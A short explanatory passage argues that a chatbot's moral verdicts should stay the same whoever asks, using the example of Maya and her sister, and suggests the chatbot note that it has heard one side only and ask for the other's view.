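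Consistency should require the same answer for everyone on some moral questions but not all. If Maya and her sister each ask a chatbot whether Maya treated her sister badly, the answer doesn't depend on who is asking, so the chatbot shouldn't blame whichever of them is absent. What someone should do next often does depend on who they are, for example on whether they can afford to give to charity. Maya and her sister would probably also tell the story differently, and a chatbot that has heard only one side can't know what the other would add. It can still be consistent by telling each of them that its verdict depends on her account being complete, and by asking what her sister would say.
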